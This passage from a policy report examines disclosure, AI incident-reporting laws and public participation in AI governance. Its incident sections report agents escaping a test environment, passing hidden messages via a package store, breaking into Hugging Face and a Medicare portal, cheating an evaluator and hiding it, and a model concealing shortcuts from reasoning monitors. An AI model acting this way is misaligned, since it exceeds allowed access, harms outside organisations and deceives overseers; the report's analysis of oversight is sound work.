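Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, takes the opposite view, that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Knodel would have liked everyone to wait for Anthropic's disclosure, and notes that even the announcement of a new group of cryptographers to review such findings fed the rumours.

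Two weeks was a reasonable time for experts to check a result that could have been serious, but people can't wait patiently for a disclosure they don't know is coming. Eurasia Review recommends short, dated statements of what is known, what remains confidential and what people should do. Its model is the European Space Agency's handling of the asteroid 2024 YR4. The agency published a 2.8% chance of impact, then updated it to 0.001% a week later. Anthropic could have announced by 26 November that it had a theoretical result about lattices, that experts were checking it and that it would publish by a certain date. This would have revealed about as much as the rumours did and caused far less confusion.

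Some apparently harmless disclosures need care too. The new group of cryptographers urged AI companies to share what they had tried to break, how hard they had tried and which systems had resisted. This would be valuable because a system that survives a determined attack deserves more trust. But if a company lists ten systems it tested and names the nine that resisted, readers can identify the one that failed. Before publishing part of a sensitive finding, a company should ask a capable colleague who hasn't seen the rest to try to work it out from that part.

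### Secrecy that protects a reputation

Organisations can also use security as an excuse for hiding something embarrassing. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an exercise in October 2024, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which about 40 researchers tested several AI systems. In two days they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the finished report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former employee said such studies had also been very difficult to release under President Biden. NIST declined to comment, so the motive remains unconfirmed.

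Some of the 139 methods may have been dangerous to publish, but that would have been a reason to remove only those and release the rest. Company representatives attended the exercise, so some of the developers whose systems were tested could start fixing the problems. Other developers and their users learned nothing from the study, though it might have helped them.

A useful test of a decision to withhold a finding is whether the organisation would still want secrecy if the finding made it look good. Another is whether it can say what would end the secrecy, such as a completed repair or a fixed date. It usually can if it is protecting patients from a dangerous chatbot, but will find this harder if it is protecting its share price, because the finding will be just as embarrassing next year.

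## Reporting incidents and meeting the transparency laws

Legislators have begun to specify what developers must report when their models cause harm, and how soon. This leaves developers less freedom than they have when they find a weakness in encryption, where they can still largely decide what to tell the public. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them.

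### What developers must report, and how fast

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Other companies may also have qualified, since developers rarely publish how much computing they use.

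SB 53 requires a report of any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

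A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The New York State Senate (2026) used the same definitions in its amendments to the RAISE Act but set a tighter deadline. In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), it starts as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company can't gain time by putting off that conclusion.

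The European code, by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), covers more kinds of harm and sets deadlines by type of harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report, including the chain of events and the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; death; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach |
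| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; the same for 24-hour cases | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
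| What the public sees | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 | Anonymised totals each year from 2028 | Nothing automatically |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states can fine only large developers. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as large, which is unlikely to deter it by itself. The European penalties are heavier, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026.

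Suppose the medicine chatbot runs on a frontier developer's model, and its advice kills a patient. Neither state law clearly requires a report, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and a wrong answer is probably not a "loss of control", a term the laws don't define. Under the EU code, the developer would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved, though the law firm Latham & Watkins finds that the code's reporting criteria leave developers some leeway.

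### Redactions and models used inside the company

SB 53 also requires disclosure when nothing has gone wrong. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include these summaries in a system card. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

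A watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone was enforcing the law.

Developers may redact what they publish if necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. For the medicine chatbot, an adequate note might read: "We removed the wording of two test questions because readers could use it to obtain a fatal dose."

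A note like this keeps the secrecy shallow. But developers have to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a company could argue that even the explanation would be dangerous. No one outside the company has to approve the redaction first. New York's rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), has almost the same wording.

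The public learns much less about models that developers use only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, the state must agree to any different schedule. Cal OES accepts the summaries through a confidential portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and may show them only to staff who need to see them. Both the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

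This is better than nothing, because officials can ask questions about a model before its release. But a developer has to publish the safety report only when it deploys a model to others, so a model it never releases needs no public report.

### The agents that left OpenAI's test environment

The largest incident of 2026 involved an OpenAI model of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed timeline, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also mentions an alert in June. The agents were meant to work separately, often without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages.

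| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; around this time, a team at OpenAI notices such activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity brings down the package store; OpenAI rebuilds it, which also wipes the messages; the agents start a new message board |
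| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to a hacking test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and trace the intrusion to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection, faster than any of the three sets of rules would require. But that was eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access, and the people who handled the outage in July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. A short legal deadline can't help much if the people who see an incident don't recognise it as one or don't tell those who would have to report it.

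In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general pointed out on 3 August that OpenAI had identified its own models only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI's statement also acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers. OpenAI later added dated clarifications. A week after the first statement, it explained that the "pre-release" model mentioned there was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

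KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report any of this, because nobody died and because SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The first reason is sound for most of the law's reporting triggers. The second overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that a UN-mandated scientific panel found that the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

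A prosecutor could therefore argue that the fourth trigger applied, but would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. The EU code fits the incident better because its five-day category covers serious cyberattacks. It is less clear whether the code covers a research model that nobody could buy in Europe.

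The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered the agents' earlier escapes from OpenAI's own controls, when the company still had a chance to prevent the attack.

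### Other incidents and their delays

In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found another case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI already knew about the posts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it was similar to ones it had already shared. That is a weak reason, since a second case is evidence that the first was not a fluke.

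OpenAI then created a disclosure process and published six more cases on 16 September. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can flag an incident and request publication, and technical staff decide whether to publish. OpenAI can also publish before it has solved the problem. It admitted that it had often waited to report several incidents together. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates that let readers calculate some of the delays.

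*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published four more cases by 16 October. The company rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government was not told until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

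Anthropic looked for incidents after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic announced the first three before the end of July, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

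| Case | Event | Discovery by the developer | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–12 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days from the break-in, 1 from discovery |
| First internet access by OpenAI's agents | 26 May | Late May | 26 August, in the full report | About 3 months |
| German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before disclosure | 5 September, a day after outsiders published | About 16 weeks from the first posts |
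| OpenAI's six cases | The earliest in October 2025 | 25 May to 9 August for four of them | 16 September | 38 to 114 days from discovery for those four |
| Medicare portal | June | By September | September, to the government | 9 to 17 weeks from the breach |
| Anthropic's first three | Before the search | After 21 July | By 31 July | At most 10 days from discovery |

Four cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000, but this isn't a reliable failure rate. Many of the transcripts may come from tests in which the model couldn't reach the internet, and the first count was incomplete, since a fourth case was added later. Still, Anthropic did well to search old records without waiting for a victim to complain, and other developers could do the same.

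Google disclosed a different sort of failure on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During a training run, it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The mistake harmed no one outside the company, and none of the three sets of rules clearly requires a developer to report it. The disclosure is still very useful to other developers, because they rely on written reasoning to detect incidents. If a model learns not to mention its shortcuts, a company could count fewer incidents while the model's behaviour gets worse.

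Most of these cases come from OpenAI, but that doesn't show that its models behave worse than other companies' models. KQED pointed out in July that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers did not mean they had no incidents. A company that searches hard for incidents and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, which is a good argument for requiring every developer to report.

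### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares what companies disclose more generally. A company scores one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing where its training data came from or how it monitors use. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies.

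| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models. Secrecy about computing power makes it harder to check which developers SB 53 covers.

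The fall from 58 to 40 partly reflects new companies and new indicators, so it doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. But IBM's score suggests that the new indicators are achievable, at least for a company that doesn't compete at the frontier. The index measures whether a company publishes information, not whether the information is correct. A developer could also publish an excellent account of its monitoring without disclosing what the monitoring found.

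### Who defines the risks and interprets the tests

Critics complain that developers largely assess their own work, deciding which risks count, choosing the tests and interpreting the results. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose the wiki event because it decided that the event was not a security incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover such events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

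Developers can reply that nobody else has access to the relevant records. Only Anthropic could have searched its 141,000 transcripts, and only OpenAI could have reconstructed what its agents did on its own network. Publishing all such records might also expose security holes or customers' data.

The reply explains why developers have to collect much of the evidence, but not why only they should interpret it. They can give outsiders access, as OpenAI did when it invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to study the Hugging Face incident. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July. That week includes the break-in but not the observations in May or the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. The outsiders could therefore study how the agents misbehaved, but not the human decisions that had made the misbehaviour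 possible.

Outsiders can sometimes detect incidents without special access. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by monitoring its own servers, and the Nightingale Collective used the wiki's edit history. But these methods only work for incidents that leave traces outside the company.

Medical device regulation shows that a regulator can be more open. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and gives the US Food and Drug Administration the top rating for accountability, partly because the agency keeps a database of harmful events and can order recalls. The ratings are one person's judgement. Rost also warns that disclosure becomes less useful when models can recognise tests. In OpenAI's own tests of its model Astra, written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour, so even the developer's privileged access may be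 less useful than it used to be.

A better law would also cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". Under that definition, OpenAI would have had an incident to report in May, when the agents had reached the internet but not yet broken into Hugging Face. But officials would receive many more reports, most of them about events that would never have hurt anyone. A brief, standard form for near misses and a full investigation for serious incidents would keep the workload manageable.

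### Signs that reporting is failing

No single sign proves that a company is hiding something, but several together should worry a regulator or a board:

- **Victims or outside researchers keep finding incidents first.** Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them.
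- **Reports omit the date of discovery.** Without it, nobody can distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure, which need different remedies.
- **The company explains its criteria only after someone exposes an unreported case.** It should be able to show that it wrote them down beforehand.
- **Incidents appear in batches.** Other developers may be running the same risk while the company waits for enough material.
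- **Staff see warning signs that never reach the people responsible for reporting.** Protection for employees who speak up helps here, but so does a simple rule about whom to tell.
- **The company reports harm but never near misses.** It may have been lucky, or nobody may be looking.
- **Official totals stay near zero while the news is full of incidents.** California's first annual summary is due from January 2027. If it contains no critical safety incidents for 2026, the likeliest explanation is that the legal definition is too narrow.

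## Choosing whom to involve, in which decisions and when

The public can learn what a developer has done from incident reports and system cards. For people to have some influence over the developer's future decisions, somebody has to choose which decision to open to participation, how much power participants will have, and who they will be. These choices depend on one another. For example, patients may be good judges of how a medical chatbot should talk to patients, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide how fast the whole AI industry should move.

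### Which decision is open

Most decisions about an AI system are of five kinds. For the medicine chatbot they might look like this:

| Decision | Question for participants | When the answer can still change something |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Should anyone offer automated advice on doses? | Before the company raises money and hires staff for it |
| How fast | Should the release wait for tests of children's doses? | Before the company promises customers a date |
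| How the model behaves | Should it answer people who have no doctor, or send them to a pharmacist? | Before training, and again at each update |
| Who gets access | Everyone, or only clinics? | Before release, because access is hard to take back |
| How to share the benefits | Should poorer patients get it free? | Before the company signs contracts that depend on the revenue, although taxes can come later |

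Developers seem most willing to involve the public in deciding how their models behave. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all run or funded exercises to do this. Changing a model's answers costs much less than cancelling or delaying the model. But a company can consult people thoroughly about behaviour and still give them no say in whether it builds a model or how fast.

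Organisers also have to specify which AI they mean, because a panel that has to give one answer for "AI" can't recommend speeding up some systems and diverting resources from others. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets, in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026). Tang wants translation to keep accelerating, but wants computing power moved to safer uses from systems that we understand even less than rockets.

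Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests that the public should set values and priorities while experts work out the technical details. This is a sensible starting point, but some technical details also involve values, as Douglas's example of the rat liver slides shows.

The public can participate before or after a decision is made, not only during it. According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do when there is no time to deliberate, and could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. For the chatbot, a panel could agree in January that two confirmed overdoses justify switching it off. If those overdoses were confirmed in June, the chatbot could be switched off without reconvening the panel.

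The Collingridge dilemma is a reason to start early, but an assembly can also be held too early. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s. Such an assembly might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change a long-term problem, and people might have kept citing that conclusion after the evidence changed. An early assembly should therefore put an expiry date on its recommendations.

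### How much power participants have

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Officials often used the word "participation" for meetings that changed nothing, so she ranked arrangements by how much power they gave people. The examples here are new, but the eight rungs are hers:

| Rung | What participants can do | Example for the medicine chatbot |
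|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | A patients' cooperative owns the chatbot |
| 7. Delegated power | Make some decisions outright | A panel can stop the release |
| 6. Partnership | Share decisions under agreed rules | The company and the panel must both approve the release |
| 5. Placation | Advise while others decide | Two patients sit on an advisory board |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | The company surveys its users |
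| 3. Informing | Receive information | The company publishes a system card |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to change their attitudes | The company runs workshops to cure "fear of AI" |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a finished decision | A "patient committee" appears in the launch advertisement |

Arnstein called the two lowest rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three degrees of citizen power. By her standard, everything California's SB 53 makes a developer publish belongs on the third rung, informing. A quick way to place a process is to ask whether the organiser can carry on if the participants say no. If so, the process is no higher than placation, the fifth rung.

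The Cambridge review board shows that advisers can shape decisions without formal power. Formally, it was a case of placation, because the city council was free to ignore it, yet its advice became law. Advice can matter a great deal when it goes to a body that can bind the developer. Brussels puts 45 citizens and 15 members of the regional parliament in the same assembly to bring advisers and decision-makers closer together, although Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) notes that the proposals of such assemblies are often non-binding.

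Arnstein favoured the upper rungs because she was writing about poor residents who had too little control over their neighbourhoods. For AI, a higher rung isn't always better. A panel that a company picked from its own customers would have no right to decide for everyone else, however much power the company gave it. But participants should always know which rung they will be on before they agree to take part.

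### Who takes part

Users are the easiest people to find. Landemore points out that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, so its owner could ask a huge number of people the same question within a week. But consulting only users leaves out people who avoid the product and people who are harmed by it without using it, such as a translator who has lost work to it.

People directly affected by a system often know things that its developers don't, as the Cumbrian farmers did. With a general-purpose model, though, it is hard to say who counts as affected. Organised interests, such as unions, patient associations and trade bodies, bring expertise and can follow a subject for years. But a few companies with a lot to gain organise much more easily than millions of people who each stand to lose a little.

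A random sample avoids some of these problems because nobody has to be organised, rich or already interested to receive an invitation. It can still miss people by chance. If a group makes up a share *s* of the population, the probability that a simple random sample of *n* people includes none of its members is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

This is the same formula as for a chatbot that passes all its tests, with the missing group in place of the undetected failure.

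| Group's share of the population | Expected members in a sample of 100 | Chance that all 100 places go to others | The same for a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.6% | Effectively zero |
| 1% | 1 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |

A simple random sample of 100 people will almost certainly include someone from a group that makes up 5% of the population, but there is a 12% chance that it will include no more than two. The problem is worse for a global panel. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's population, so a sample of the same size drawn from the whole world would include no Kenyans about half the time.

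Organisers therefore use quotas. They usually invite a large number of people at random, ask those who accept for details such as age, sex, region and education, and then draw a panel that matches the population on those details. For its 2024 assembly on online fraud, Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to mirror the population, according to a transcript in SayIt. Quotas prevent the draw from producing, by chance, a panel with only men or with nobody from the south. They can also reserve a place for a small group, although one person can hardly speak for all of it.

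Quotas do not remove bias in who accepts the invitation. Suppose that 30% of a hypothetical population is worried about AI, and that worried people accept an invitation 10% of the time while everyone else accepts 4% of the time. Of 10,000 people invited, 300 worried people and 280 others say yes, so 52% of the volunteers are worried. If the same pattern holds within every sex, age group and region, a panel whose quotas match the population on all three will still be about 52% worried, compared with 30% of the population.

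Organisers can ask volunteers how they feel about AI and add a quota for that. To set the quota, they need to know how the whole population feels, but survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. Organisers also cannot set a quota for everything that makes people accept an invitation, such as confidence in speaking to strangers. Raising the acceptance rate helps more than adding quotas, because it limits how much those who accept can differ from the whole population.

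A random panel can also call witnesses. For the chatbot, 100 residents could weigh the evidence, including testimony from kidney patients and pharmacists. The panel would then be less likely to favour its own interests, and the people who know most about the danger would still be heard.

Whether to involve one country or many depends mainly on how far the effects reach. A national panel is cheaper and has a government that can act on its advice, so it suits decisions about schools or public services. A global process better suits decisions about the pace of frontier AI, which affects everyone, since only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. The format can vary from place to place. In a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang suggests using formats people already know, such as village assemblies in India or town meetings in New England, together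 with an online tool that looks for statements on which opposing groups agree.

### Four proposals

Four recent proposals apply these choices to frontier AI. Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly on the pace of development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 Americans to choose model constitutions, the documents in which developers set out the values and rules a model should follow. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of the UN's work on AI. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

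| Proposal | Who convenes it | What binds | How quickly it could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global assembly | A body independent of AI companies and national governments; in a related plan, Landemore suggests the UN | In the related plan, reputation and diplomatic pressure | In the related plan, a first draft within months and the full process over several years |
| Frazier's council | The US government would have to set it up | Developers that want certain federal contracts must adopt one of its constitutions | After a three-month briefing, plus the time needed to create the rule |
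| Citizens' Track | Campaign groups, with the non-profit Connected by Data as interim secretariat | Nothing | Local assemblies could begin at once, but UN bodies act on their own timetable |
| Superintelligence statement | Nobody named | Nothing, unless governments enact the ban | It describes a condition, with no process for meeting it |

Landemore and Tang begin by noting that several heads of AI companies say they would like to slow down, but each company fears its competitors, and the US and Chinese governments fear each other. Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, the best result for all of them, but any hunter who expects the others to give up will chase a hare. Many people instead treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

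Some invented payoffs show why the distinction matters. The numbers are what one country gets:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Slowing down is therefore better when *q* is above two thirds. A country that is 50% confident in its rival will race, but it would slow down if its confidence rose to 70%. Suppose instead that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 rather than 3. Racing is then worth 3*q* + 2 on average, which is more than 4*q* for any probability, so the country would race however much it trusted its rival.

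Landemore and Tang conclude that both sides need assurance, which requires verification and a witness everyone believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But evaluators engaged by the companies to judge them against limits the companies set won't reassure a rival government. A global assembly is meant to be more credible because it would represent neither the companies nor the two governments.

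The argument depends on whether governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a lead. Landemore and Tang think they would, because a lead might ruin the leader too. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes a US Federal Trade Commission official who said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely", where SI means superintelligence. The official may value the lead more than safety, or may assume that China will never slow down. An assembly could help only in the second case. It would also need inspectors whom both governments let into their data centres, and Beijing's permission to recruit the Chinese sixth of its members, so it couldn't be as independent of governments as Landemore and Tang would like.

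Landemore's related plan, published the month before, is more detailed. It begins with AI companies using their chatbots to ask people worldwide what they want from AI and what it should never do. People would then test and correct the resulting draft in live online discussions. The last stage would involve local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. She compares the final text's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. That threat would worry small countries more than the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

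Frazier's plan is narrower and gives developers a clearer reason to comply. Council members would serve for two years and choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations, or members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the candidates and test models trained on them. Developers could ignore the council if they gave up the contracts, but Frazier expects few would, and thinks private customers would come to prefer approved models as well.

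One hundred laypeople can realistically choose among complete texts, and the two-year term reduces the danger of locking in early opinions. But the council would have no say in whether or how fast companies build more powerful models, and it would give people outside the United States no say. A future administration could also abolish it or ignore its choices. Still, this is the only one of the four plans that specifies a penalty for a company that ignores the public's answer.

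About 30 organisations, including groups in India and Uganda, support the Citizens' Track. It builds on a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

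The need for something like it was plain that same month, when the UN Security Council discussed AI. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that the Council heard from company heads and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but from nobody in civil society or the Global South apart from member countries' representatives. The main advantage of the Citizens' Track is that it can start small without anyone's permission. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had already suggested one inexpensive design, in which an expert group pays existing assemblies to take up AI. For example, a standing assembly on the climate could consider AI's effects on the environment.

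The weakness of a citizens' track at UN meetings is that governments may listen politely and do nothing. Even the UN's special summit on AI safety in Barbados did not aim to negotiate formal rules, as Goldberg explains in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Unless governments promised in advance to answer its recommendations, the track would be consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

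Of the four, only the superintelligence statement gives the public a say in whether to build the technology at all. It puts the burden on those who want to go ahead, because the ban stays if nobody consults the public. Its two conditions also separate the technical question, which it leaves to scientists, from the question of whether people want the technology.

But "strong public buy-in" could mean 60% in an opinion poll, a referendum in every country or the approval of a global assembly, and these could easily give different answers. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. This is evidence against buy-in in the US today, but it doesn't show what would change people's minds. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, warns that polls give only broad indications of how people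 judge different proposals. A law based on the statement would have to specify whose approval counts, and how and how often to measure it.

### Too slow, unelected or open to capture

Critics of these plans can fairly say that AI develops faster than assemblies can deliberate. DemocracyNext, a group that promotes assemblies, replies in *AI governance* that deliberation may slow things down just enough to make decisions legitimate and safe. This is a good answer if developers wait for the result, but they currently have no obligation to. Landemore would produce a rough text quickly and improve it later. Frazier would let the standards centre reconvene the council with sample amendments when models change. Agreeing on limits in advance seems the most convincing reply, because the deliberation is then finished before an emergency begins.

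Nobody votes for the members of a random panel, but Landemore and Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, argue that elections favour people who are good at winning power, who may not be the most committed to the common good. Bouricius adds that candidates need free time, money and connections. Qubit's *Létezik demokrácia választás nélkül?* (2026) reports both arguments in a Hungarian account of their podcast appearance.

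This is a reasonable criticism of elections, but it doesn't give a panel authority over people who never agreed to the lottery, and the panel has usually disbanded before its advice affects anyone. Most of the supporters Internazionale interviewed accept this and want elected politicians to keep the final decision. That works for Frazier's council, which an elected government would create. But no elected government represents the whole world, so without a global assembly, the decision stays with executives and officials whom most of the world didn't elect either.

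Landemore gives a weaker answer to the related complaint that a consultation through chatbots would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity. She concedes the point, but replies that many early constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. In many countries that correction took more than a century, and there may not be that much time to correct decisions about AI.

The remaining objection is that companies or governments could capture the process. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, argues in Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* that random selection removes the pressures of re-election and campaign finance, and with them much of the reason for lobbying. But companies can still try to influence the people who set the agenda and write the briefing. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and AI companies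 could submit constitutions too, so the council might choose freely among options that the industry had already shaped.

Landemore's chatbot consultation is more open to company influence, because the companies would own the system that summarises what people said about them. She cites an investigation by The Economist of 25 models, whose apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries compared. As safeguards, she proposes having several models debate so that their disagreements are recorded, letting people correct the draft, and having the UN guarantee that the companies don't end up owning the process. The safeguards that rely on people are the most important, since a handful of companies would still own all the models.

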